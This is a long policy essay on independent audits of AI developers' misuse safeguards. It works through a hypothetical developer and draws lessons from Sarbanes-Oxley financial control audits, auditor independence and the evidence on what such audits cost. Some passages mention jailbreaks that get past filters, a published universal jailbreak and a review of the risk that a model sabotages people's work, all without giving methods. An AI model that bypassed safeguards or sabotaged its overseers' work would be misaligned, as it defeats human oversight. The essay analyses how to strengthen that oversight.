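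| The restricted list, the location of weight copies, the level of activity that triggers an alert | The board and any regulator only |

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar split, with full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. A company might redact whatever embarrasses it, so the auditor should approve every redaction and state publicly how many findings the company has withheld.

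Announcing a material weakness in weight security, even without details, could encourage a thief. Capable spies will probably try to steal the weights anyway, but criminals may not have thought of it. A reasonable compromise is to tell the regulator at once and let the company delay the public announcement for up to 30 days while it fixes the problem. After that, the company should disclose that the weakness exists, even if it isn't fixed, but not how to exploit it.

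Larkfield's stale access rights would stay out of the public report under the accounting rules, which require an adverse opinion only for material weaknesses. The rules also bar the auditor from stating that there were no lesser deficiencies, because the audit does not search for all of them.

### A model opinion

Desai warns that when an assessment leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. The opinion should therefore state what was excluded. In the sample wording that Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level of assurance, the auditors first state the limits of their work, a three-week evaluation using only programming access, and then report that they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, the auditors could say that they had repeated the company's own capability tests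 and confirmed that it followed its release rules, which Larkfield's auditor could not have said about the May launch.

Because the restricted list is confidential, the auditor could approve this summary for readers who can't see the full report:

> We examined whether Larkfield's safeguards against catastrophic misuse of Model L met the limits set by its board from 1 January to 30 June 2027. In our opinion they did not, because of two material weaknesses.
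>
> One engineer could turn off the misuse filter without approval, and on 9 April the service ran without it for six hours. Larkfield has since added an automatic shutdown, which worked when we tested it in June. On 11 May Larkfield released a version of Model L although it knew of a serious way past the filter. It fixed that flaw on 20 May, but managers could still approve such a release without telling the board when our period ended.
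>
> We examined the filter, user vetting, monitoring, release decisions and the controls over every copy of the weights that we or Larkfield identified. We give no opinion on whether the board's limits are strict enough, whether a state could steal the weights, or whether someone could train an imitation of Model L on its answers. Our opinion does not cover any version of the model or filter introduced after 30 June.
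>
> We withheld the technical details of two findings because they could help an attacker. Larkfield's board has the full report.
>
> 31 August 2027

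## Choosing and overseeing the auditor

An auditor who signs an adverse opinion on Larkfield is telling a paying client that its safeguards have failed, and Larkfield can hire a different auditor next year. Financial auditors face the same pressure to be lenient, and Congress wrote several protections against it into law after Enron. The White House Accord requires an auditor but includes almost none of those protections. California's two laws on AI auditors include some of them, but the state doesn't require anyone to have the audits those laws cover.

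### What stands behind a financial auditor's signature

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen also ran much of Enron's internal audit. If Andersen's auditors had criticised Enron's controls, they would have put both fees at risk and partly criticised their own firm's work. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore bars auditors from keeping a client's books, designing its financial systems or running its internal audit.

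The act also took the choice of auditor away from management. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets the fee and can end the contract, so the finance chief can't dismiss an auditor for finding errors in the accounts. The table compares these and other protections with those in the Accord and California's laws, using the text of SB 813 and the summary of AB 1405, both from CalMatters.

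| Protection | Financial auditors | White House Accord | California's laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | No shares in the client, and no work on its books, financial systems or internal audit | "Independent", without a definition | No covered audit if a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity |
| Pay | No fee that depends on the result | No rule | Market rates, but no designated organisation may accept a fee that depends on the result |
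| Jobs with the client | A firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on its audit in the past year | No rule | Auditors can't negotiate for or accept a job with the client during the audit |
| Appointment | Independent directors hire and dismiss the auditor | A board committee oversees the auditor's work | Before designating an organisation, the state must consider whether it is free from the client's control |
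| Inspection | By the PCAOB, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for others | None | The state can investigate alleged violations |
| Sanctions | Fines, bans and lawsuits by investors | None | Loss of registration or designation, and referral to the attorney general |

Under the Accord, a firm could write Larkfield's filter procedures in October and audit them the following June. Desai, who heads the security assessment firm Schellman, says an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny in such a case, and criticises the Accord for leaving conflicts of interest undefined. The problem could arise soon, because accounting firms are already advising on the Accord. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) is guidance for directors from EY, one of the four largest accounting firms. General guidance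 creates no conflict, but a firm that goes on to design a developer's controls shouldn't audit them.

The deadlines that Stan reported also make it harder for directors to choose the auditor, because the companies are to hire one a month before the board committee's target meeting date. Unless a company already has such a committee, its managers will probably choose the auditor who will check their work.

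Lawsuits would put less pressure on an AI auditor than on a financial one. An investor who loses money can argue that they bought shares in reliance on a false opinion. Most victims of a biological attack would never have heard of Larkfield's auditor, so they would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed a duty to strangers, which US courts are often reluctant to accept. The damages could also far exceed what the auditor can pay. A firm with $50 million in assets and insurance can lose no more than that, whether its mistake contributes to $1 billion of harm or $100 billion. Inspection is therefore more important for AI audits than for financial ones, because an inspector can find careless work before anyone is hurt.

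### Who could do the work

Illinois has ordered audits of AI developers, but no profession exists to do them, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* The nearest candidates each meet some of the requirements.

| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Strong on records, sampling and controls, weak on attacking models | Long practice with clients' confidential records | Detailed professional rules, but the large firms also sell advice | Large staffs, few of them AI specialists |
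| Security assessors, such as Schellman and A-LIGN | Strong on networks and access rights, weaker on biology | Already inspect clients' systems for SOC 2 reports | Professional standards, but the client chooses and pays them | Enough for routine controls, less for attacks on models |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR | Strong on what models can do, weaker on company records | Depends on developers' goodwill | Some take money from developers | Small teams |
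| Government institutes | Strong on attacks, with possible access to secret knowledge | Early access to some models, by agreement | No need for developers' fees, but subject to political priorities | Limited by public budgets and pay |

Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That requirement seems too strict for access reviews, which an ordinary IT auditor can check. It fits the misuse filter better, because auditing the filter requires biologists and people who can write jailbreaks.

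Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the result. For Larkfield, an accounting firm could test approvals and records while a specialist evaluator attacks the filter. The attestation standards require the accountants to understand a specialist's work well enough to judge it, so they couldn't simply attach the evaluator's report to their own. If they can't judge the work, the evaluator should sign a separate conclusion.

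Brundage and colleagues think governments shouldn't do the audits themselves, because most have trouble hiring enough experts and keeping up with new models. They would have private firms do most of the work while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. They also don't want the authorities that regulate AI to control all the evidence about it.

Specialist evaluators are more likely than accounting firms to depend on a single client's fees. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra precautions when one major client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years running. If an evaluator worked only for the Accord's six signatories and they all paid the same, each would provide about 17 percent of its fees. A small evaluator that lost Larkfield as a client might have to lay off staff, while an accounting firm with thousands of clients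 could manage without much trouble.

One remedy is for every developer to pay into a common fund. An outside body would use the fund to pay auditors and would assign them to companies, so a developer could not withhold fees from an auditor it disliked. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into such payment models, and would require someone other than the developer to pay for the more demanding audits they propose. California's SB 813 still lets the developer pay.

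### What developers have let outsiders see and publish

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than ordinary users. Those who saw confidential material usually worked under private contracts, and developers could strongly influence what these evaluators examined and published. Some developers' safety reports did not name the evaluators.

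METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk came closer to an audit. METR assessed an argument that the company had already written, much as a financial auditor tests managers' own assessment, and the review is public. But it covered the risk that a model might itself undermine people's work, not misuse by customers. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published in 2025. Review before release was especially useful because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

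That year OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, and each published its findings. Competitors have the necessary skill and don't depend on each other's fees. But they have other reasons to bias their findings. They could criticize harshly to win customers, or mildly in the hope of getting the same treatment in return.

In spring 2026, METR had a month's access to unreleased models at four developers at once, according to Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Testing several companies in the same period makes them easier to compare. Gadinis also notes that the UK AI Security Institute published the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5, but still needs OpenAI's consent for early access to the next model.

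Developers also worry about leaks, and evaluators don't want developers to learn their test questions. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried PySyft, software from OpenMined that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material secret. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial service.

None of these engagements tested a developer's controls over six months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered an arrangement closer to such a test. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

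Critics told Krywko that this arrangement would weaken the evaluators' independence. Edwards, a law professor, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo predicted that evaluators who go to staff drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends. But Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who talk to staff every day will learn more and probably grow friendlier with them. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead audit partner to hand over a client after five years to limit a milder form of this problem. Evaluators who sit beside the staff should probably move on sooner, after a year or two.

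Both critics worry about Anthropic's right to redact, and Edwards expects commercial and political motives to influence what the company removes. Suppose an evaluator wrote that the filter failed on 12 of 30 pathogens and named three of them. Anthropic could fairly remove the names, but not the number 12. If the evaluator has to approve each cut, or can at least say publicly that they objected to one, the company will find it harder to use security as an excuse for hiding a bad result.

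### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a three-week test from years of inspection. More than 40 people contributed to the paper. Some work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and so have an interest in more auditing. Contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

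| Level | Duration | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | A short test found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; incident history, decision records and staff in several departments | The company's own tests are repeatable, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
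| 3: high | Several years | Every model, document and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion among several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

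A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2, which would cost roughly $1 million or more per audit, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. Level 4 is meant for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

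The levels are also meant to rule out what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor might test Larkfield's public app thoroughly and never learn that one large customer uses Model L with a weaker filter. Or the filter might be sound while the research computers that hold the weights are poorly protected. A higher level requires the auditor to examine more of the company, and more closely.

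Larkfield's audit would come close to level 2. The auditor reads logs, interviews staff, attacks the filter and checks whether the company followed its release rules. But at this level the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving them. If managers secretly ran an unfiltered copy of Model L for a favoured customer, the auditor could easily miss it.

The names of the levels could confuse anyone who knows accounting. "Reasonable assurance", the standard of an ordinary financial audit, already means a high level of confidence, while Brundage and colleagues call level 3 "high" and considered it unfeasible in early 2026. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that Larkfield removed former employees' access on time, because that claim is narrow and the records are good, but not that Larkfield as a whole is safe from misuse. A report should therefore state how confident the auditor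 is in each claim and which parts of the company they examined.

### Joining control audits to technical tests

The AICPA and AIUC's joint service is an early attempt to combine an examination of a company's controls with technical testing. The company undergoes a SOC 2 examination and also seeks certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, which involves quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents.

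For Larkfield, a combination like this would cover the gaps that either check would leave on its own. A SOC 2 examination could show whether two people had approved each change to the filter, which a technical test could not. The technical test could find a bypass even if every change had been approved. Quarterly tests would still be too infrequent, because the filter would go through about 13 versions between tests.

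AIUC also brings in insurance. Brundage and colleagues cite its standard as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. An insurer that accepts a lax audit may have to pay for the accidents that follow, which gives it a reason to care about audit quality that a fixed-fee auditor doesn't have. This incentive works best for ordinary losses, such as an agent refunding the wrong customers. Because policies cap what an insurer pays, a catastrophe with losses of 1,000 times the cap costs the insurer no more than one with losses of twice the cap.

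### Who should write the rules and inspect the auditors

People at Schellman and A-LIGN, which both sell assessments, want rules for assessors. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan, adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Suppose one firm offers Larkfield a six-month audit for $1.5 million and another offers a three-week audit for $300,000. Larkfield could announce that it had hired an independent auditor in either case, so the careful firm may well lose the work.

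Rules on qualifications can also keep out competitors. A rule requiring years of experience with SOC 2 reports would favour Schellman and A-LIGN and exclude a small group of excellent jailbreakers. Regulators should therefore test whether applicants can do the job, for example by asking them to find weaknesses planted in a filter.

Gadinis thinks the main thing missing is a written standard for auditors to check against, and he wants an independent board to write it. He doesn't trust a federal agency with the job. He writes that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so a president could dismiss any AI regulator who displeased him.

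His model is the way international accounting standards are set. Professional bodies set up a standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

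The case for such a board is good, but its history shows how much it depended on government. The club reformed because it wanted something from the SEC, and companies follow the standards because laws require them to. AI developers would need a similar reason to accept rules they disliked. They also can't wait the 28 years it took to get from the first committee to the independent board. The veto is the most useful part of the model for AI, because no single president can fill the board with allies if several governments share the veto.

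A board that writes standards also doesn't check whether auditors follow them. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts, and a separate body, the PCAOB, inspects auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards, which Gadinis might see as a way for a president to interfere. But if no public authority backed the inspector, a developer could ignore it and hire an auditor who had lost accreditation.

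Wheeler's Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, starts from the need for AI companies to serve the public interest. Even an incorruptible auditor can't ensure that Larkfield serves it if the company's board sets a lax limit, so someone who answers to the public has to set the limit, or at least have the power to reject it.

California may take on that job. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents a state report from November that recommends that the state set baseline standards, with mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. These are still only recommendations, but Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on the two auditor laws.

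The software industry objected to a much less demanding proposal than this. In an August letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) called the law premature because California had not decided which AI systems need an audit or what an audit should cover. It preferred international standards to a separate Californian system and warned that companies might feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits because courts could consider them in lawsuits. Its members include Microsoft, EY and OpenAI, although OpenAI supported the law.

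The alliance is right that SB 813 sets few firm qualifications. The state must consider whether an organisation has enough technical expertise, but the law requires no minimum experience, accreditation or independent check of the organisation's methods. The worry about duplicate audits is also fair, though the law requires the state to accept similar reports prepared for other purposes where practicable. The charge that California acted too early is weaker for frontier developers. Illinois had already ordered audits when the alliance wrote, and the six signatories promised theirs a month later. The alliance would rely instead on risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves, so outsiders would still have to take Larkfield's word.

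Whoever inspects the auditors will need good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. Financial auditors must keep their working papers for seven years so an inspector can see what they tested and why they were satisfied. Larkfield's auditor should also keep the failed attacks, the hours each tester worked and a secure way to run the filter version they tested. An inspector could then hire another team to attack the same version and see whether that team finds a bypass the auditor should have found.

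## What two decades of Section 404 audits show

Auditors have given opinions on companies' financial controls since late 2004, so researchers can compare thousands of opinions with what later happened to the companies. The results are a useful guide to AI audits because financial auditors have advantages that Larkfield's auditor lacks, including settled accounting rules, a public inspector and the threat of investor lawsuits.

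### How often controls and audits fail

When the SEC proposed its wider exemption in May 2026, it published a table of failure rates by company size. The table counts a restatement, which is a company's published correction of accounts it has already issued, only if the error was material.

| Company | Managers reported ineffective controls (average, 2021–2024) | Of those reporting ineffective controls in 2024, share that had done so four years running | Later restated that year's accounts (average, 2021–2023) |
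|---|---|---|---|
| Large (public float of $700 million or more) | 5.2% | 11% | 1.6% |
| Medium-sized | 15.7% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Small or low-revenue, exempt from the auditor's opinion | 41.8% | 69% | 5.4% |

The restatement column excludes emerging growth companies, which restated much more often, partly because of a 2021 accounting problem at shell companies formed to buy other businesses.

Auditors issue adverse opinions about as often as managers report ineffective controls. Where the SEC had both the auditor's opinion and the managers' report, it found only two disagreements. But managers and auditors tell each other about material weaknesses before either reports, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. Neither rate counts weaknesses that a company found and fixed before year-end.

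Inspectors have often found fault with the audits themselves. In 2010 the PCAOB inspected 309 combined audits of accounts and controls. In 46 of them, or 15 percent, it found that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on controls. More recent figures also include failures in auditing the accounts. In 2024 inspectors found that the firm had too little evidence for at least one of its opinions in 39 percent of the audits they examined, and in 20 percent of those by the four largest firms. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. An opinion may also be right even if the firm had too little evidence for it.

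### How well the opinions warn investors

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts and had control weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. Only 32.4 percent had disclosed a material weakness in their original reports, and that share fell over the years studied. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

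This sample leaves out the system's successes, because when an auditor finds a weakness and the company fixes it before any error reaches the accounts, there is nothing to restate. Rice and Weber accept that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

They also found that companies were less likely to disclose their weaknesses if they needed outside capital, were larger, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for other services. Frontier AI developers are large and need enormous amounts of capital, and several may well hire one of the largest audit firms. Companies were more likely to disclose their weaknesses if their auditor had put in more effort or if they had recently changed their auditor or managers.

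A later study by Radu and Zanella compared 53 companies that had restated their accounts with 53 that had not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, summarises the study in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Auditors had given adverse opinions on controls to 34 percent of the restating companies, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The rate for the other companies was about 6 percent, or 28.3 percentage points lower.

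If these rates held for 1,000 companies, 50 of which had materially wrong accounts, auditors would give adverse opinions to 17 of the 50 and to about 54 of the other 950. A company with an adverse opinion would have a 24 percent chance of having wrong accounts, compared with 5 percent for the whole group and 3.6 percent for a company with a clean opinion. An adverse opinion would therefore be a serious warning, but a clean one would lower the estimated risk only slightly.

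The results for fraud are similar. GAO describes a 2017 study by Donelson, Ege and McInnis of 127 frauds that came to light between 2005 and 2010. Companies with a reported material weakness were more likely to have a fraud emerge within three years, but auditors had reported one beforehand in only 36 of the 127 cases (28 percent).

### Silicon Valley Bank's clean opinion

On 24 February 2023, the accounting firm KPMG approved the 2022 accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and concluded that the company's controls over financial reporting had been effective on 31 December. The bank collapsed two weeks later, and California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March.

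The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 it reported one group of bonds at about $91 billion, although they would have sold for about $76 billion. The difference nearly equalled its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed the higher figure because the bank said it would hold the bonds to maturity, and its annual report also disclosed the market value. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling other bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

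| Question a depositor might have had | Did the opinion on controls cover it? |
|---|---|
| Would the company catch a material error in the reported value of its bonds? | Yes |
| Would it disclose what the bonds were worth on the market? | Yes |
| Was it wise to hold so many long-term bonds? | No |
| Could the bank survive if its customers panicked? | No |

KPMG's opinion on controls could therefore be correct even though the bank was close to failure. A depositor who took "effective internal control" to mean that the bank controlled its risks would have misunderstood the opinion. Critics of the audit have a better argument about the accounts. A bank may use the higher value only if it can keep the bonds, and this bank could keep them only as long as its depositors did not rush to withdraw their money.

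The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, later reported that 31 of its warnings were still unresolved when the bank failed. It also found that managers had changed the assumptions in their models when the results showed too much interest-rate risk. The warnings dealt with the danger that destroyed the bank, but they were confidential, so the public saw the clean opinion without them. Larkfield's customers could be misled in the same way if they heard only that its safety report had passed an audit.

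An earlier case of this kind than Silicon Valley Bank was the brokerage MF Global, which collapsed in 2011 with customers' money missing. In *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting*, Ribstein (2011) cited the collapse as a reason to doubt that control reports prevent enough fraud to justify their cost, but he also noted that such anecdotes are no substitute for broader evidence.

### What the auditor's opinion adds

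The exemptions for small companies let researchers compare similar companies with and without the requirement. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses the early rule that let companies with a public float below $75 million delay compliance. Companies just above the line reported more cautious earnings than those just below it and relied less on accounting estimates that managers can adjust to flatter the results. But compliance was expensive, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. These findings reflect the combined effect of management's assessment and the auditor's opinion, because companies below the line could delay both.

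Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, looked only at the auditor's part. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some exempt companies neither reported nor fixed ineffective controls, which cost them $719 million in weaker operating performance. The total value of their shares also fell by $935 million later than it would have if they had reported the problems. That figure shouldn't be added to the $719 million, because the delay mostly moved money from people who bought shares before the fall to people who sold before it.

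On these figures, the exemption cost nearly twice what it saved. But nobody can observe an unreported weakness directly, so the result depends on how well the researchers estimated which companies had one. Shareholders of every exempt company benefited from lower fees, while the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported.

More recent evidence favours the exemption. In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from having an auditor check their controls. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, compared changes at these companies with changes at companies just above the threshold. They found no evidence that the newly exempt companies had more material weaknesses or more errors in their accounts. The finding on errors is more convincing, because a company may notice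 fewer weaknesses when no auditor checks its controls. Companies with little revenue also have fewer transactions that they could record incorrectly.

Management's assessment seems to help even without an auditor's opinion. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies with a market value below $150 million. After small companies exempt from the audit had to start assessing their own controls, their risk of a material misstatement fell more than at slightly larger companies in the same period. A developer that has never tested its own safeguards may therefore gain a good deal from doing so, even before an outside audit.

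### What the audits cost

Nobody knows exactly what Section 404(b) costs, because audit firms charge one fee for the accounts and the controls together. GAO estimated the cost from 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median company's audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, when some companies paid for practice runs, and it rose by $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all public companies.

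Internal work often costs more than the extra audit fee. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with a single location spent about $700,000 a year on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, not counting audit fees, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. An audit committee member told GAO that their auditor's hours on testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands for more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

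These sums are a heavier burden for small companies. Frank Watanabe, who runs the biotechnology company Arcutis, testified at the same hearing as Cunningham that his audit fees roughly doubled under Section 404(b) and reached $2.2 million in 2024. That was more than 1 percent of the company's revenue, which was below $200 million. A frontier developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend only 0.1 percent of it on a $5 million audit of its safeguards. For such a company, the time the audit takes from its few biosecurity and security specialists is likely to matter more than the fee.

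### The dispute over Section 404(b)

Cunningham told Congress in 2025 that Section 404(b) had become expensive paperwork. He cited research by the Center for Audit Quality on control reports issued before material restatements between 2013 and 2022. Depending on the year, only 8 to 26 percent of those reports mentioned an accounting problem behind the later restatement. In most years, 50 to 60 percent of reports issued after a restatement disclosed a weakness. He concluded that the reports are better at explaining problems after a restatement than at warning of them beforehand.

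He also argued that restatements remain common, with 479 in 2024, and that compliance costs have helped drive companies off the stock market. His argument about restatements is weaker than his argument about warnings. Restatements have fallen by 73 percent from 1,788 in 2006, while by his own figures the number of public companies has fallen by less than 40 percent since the act. Some of the early surge in restatements may also have come from auditors finding old errors, which is what Congress wanted. Ewens, Xiao and Xu found in a 2024 study, which the SEC cites, that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies.

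John Coates, a Harvard law professor, defended the law at the same hearing. He said fraudulent misstatements were still far below their pre-2002 level, and credited inspections and private lawsuits together. He also described Sarbanes-Oxley as a disclosure law, under which managers can keep a control their auditor dislikes and tell investors about the disagreement. Cunningham answered that this is true only in theory, because the auditor still has to do all the required tests and the company has to respond. The SEC's count of two disagreements suggests that companies rarely use the freedom Coates described.

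Abigail Allen, an accounting professor who testified alongside them, found with her co-authors that Section 404 improved financial reporting at mature companies but not at young, fast-growing ones that invest heavily in research. Research spending at the young companies fell by 9 to 12 percent relative to their size, and patent filings fell by 6 percent. Allen suggested formal controls suit routine work better than exploratory research. She also thought young companies gain less from the audits because they have little spare cash and a few large owners who can watch managers closely.

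Frontier developers resemble Allen's young companies in their growth and research spending, but her explanation for the missing benefit doesn't apply to misuse. A large shareholder has good reason to stop managers from inflating profits, but much less reason to stop them from launching a profitable model with a weak filter, because most of the harm would fall on strangers.

The dispute has continued over the SEC's 2026 proposal. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors and so has an interest in their fees, objects in *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) that the proposal would exempt about 60 percent of the companies that now need the auditor's opinion. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote to the SEC that Congress meant the relief for new companies to be temporary, and the proposal would make it the permanent default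 for most companies.

Cunningham's most useful warning for AI is that companies may design controls to be easy to audit rather than to work well. Larkfield could, for example, replace an experienced analyst's judgement with a checklist because a checklist leaves better records.

### Learning without catastrophes

This research was possible because accounting failures are frequent and usually come to light. When a company restates its accounts, researchers can check whether the auditor missed something in the earlier opinion. Catastrophic misuse is rare, and a single case could kill thousands of people before anyone learned from it.

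Suppose each unaudited developer had a 1 percent chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a good audit halved that chance. Researchers would need about 4,700 company-years with the audit and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Six developers would take more than 1,500 years to produce that much data. In 2020, according to figures Cunningham cites, about 3,100 companies filed an auditor's opinion on their financial controls and another 3,100 filed only management's assessment. At that rate, accounting researchers get as much data in about 18 months.

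AI auditors can learn faster from smaller failures. If someone finds a reusable bypass in September, Larkfield can try it on the stored version of the filter that the auditor tested in June. If it works, the auditor missed it, and Larkfield could publish a correction, much as a company restates its accounts. If the auditor found two bypasses in June and others later found eight more that would have worked then, the auditor found at most 20 percent of the bypasses that existed. A board could compare that share with other auditors' results.

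This method can't reveal a theft of weights that nobody notices, and an auditor who is good at finding ordinary bypasses may still miss the rare one that leads to mass deaths. Feedback also doesn't guarantee improvement. Rice and Weber found that companies became less likely to disclose weaknesses over time, even though hundreds of restatements every year showed auditors what they had missed.

### Better records, accountable executives and early repair

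Some benefits of Section 404 don't depend on predicting disasters. The most obvious is better records, though the evidence is mainly self-reported. Several of the 17 audit committee members GAO interviewed said the auditor's opinion had made control work more disciplined, including written policies and routine account reconciliation. Most respondents to Protiviti's surveys from 2019 to 2021 also named better controls as a main benefit. The people who run a system may overrate it, but even a modest improvement in records would help Larkfield's auditor, who could hardly begin without logs and signed approvals.

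The evidence on executive accountability is mixed. Cunningham cites a 2023 study by Bajra and colleagues in which financial statements improved when executives certified them under Section 302, but not when companies complied with Section 404. This suggests that making named people answer for a claim may improve its quality more than auditing the controls behind it. But executives have had little to fear from hiding a weakness. Rice, Weber and Wu studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between 2004 and 2010, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News. Companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that had not, according to the American Accounting Association's report of the study.

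A regulator who copied that pattern would discourage AI developers from disclosing weaknesses. If Larkfield reports in May that its filter has a serious gap and then suffers an attack, its own report will be the best evidence against it. The penalty for concealing a known weakness should therefore be much larger than any penalty for disclosing one.

Early repair is the best-supported benefit of these audits. Ge and colleagues attribute the $719 million loss to weaknesses that companies failed to fix. The SEC's figures are consistent with this. Among companies with ineffective controls in 2024, 69 percent of the exempt ones had reported them for four years running, compared with 11 percent of the large ones. Size explains some of that gap, because large companies can afford to hire more accountants. Repairs can be slow even at audited companies. Cunningham cites a study of 733 companies that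 reported material weaknesses in the early years of Section 404, in which 59 percent fixed the problem within a year and 30 percent were still reporting the same one three years later. Investors can usually tolerate a year's delay, but Larkfield's bypass in May was dangerous throughout the nine days it stayed open, so an AI audit should measure repair times in hours and days.
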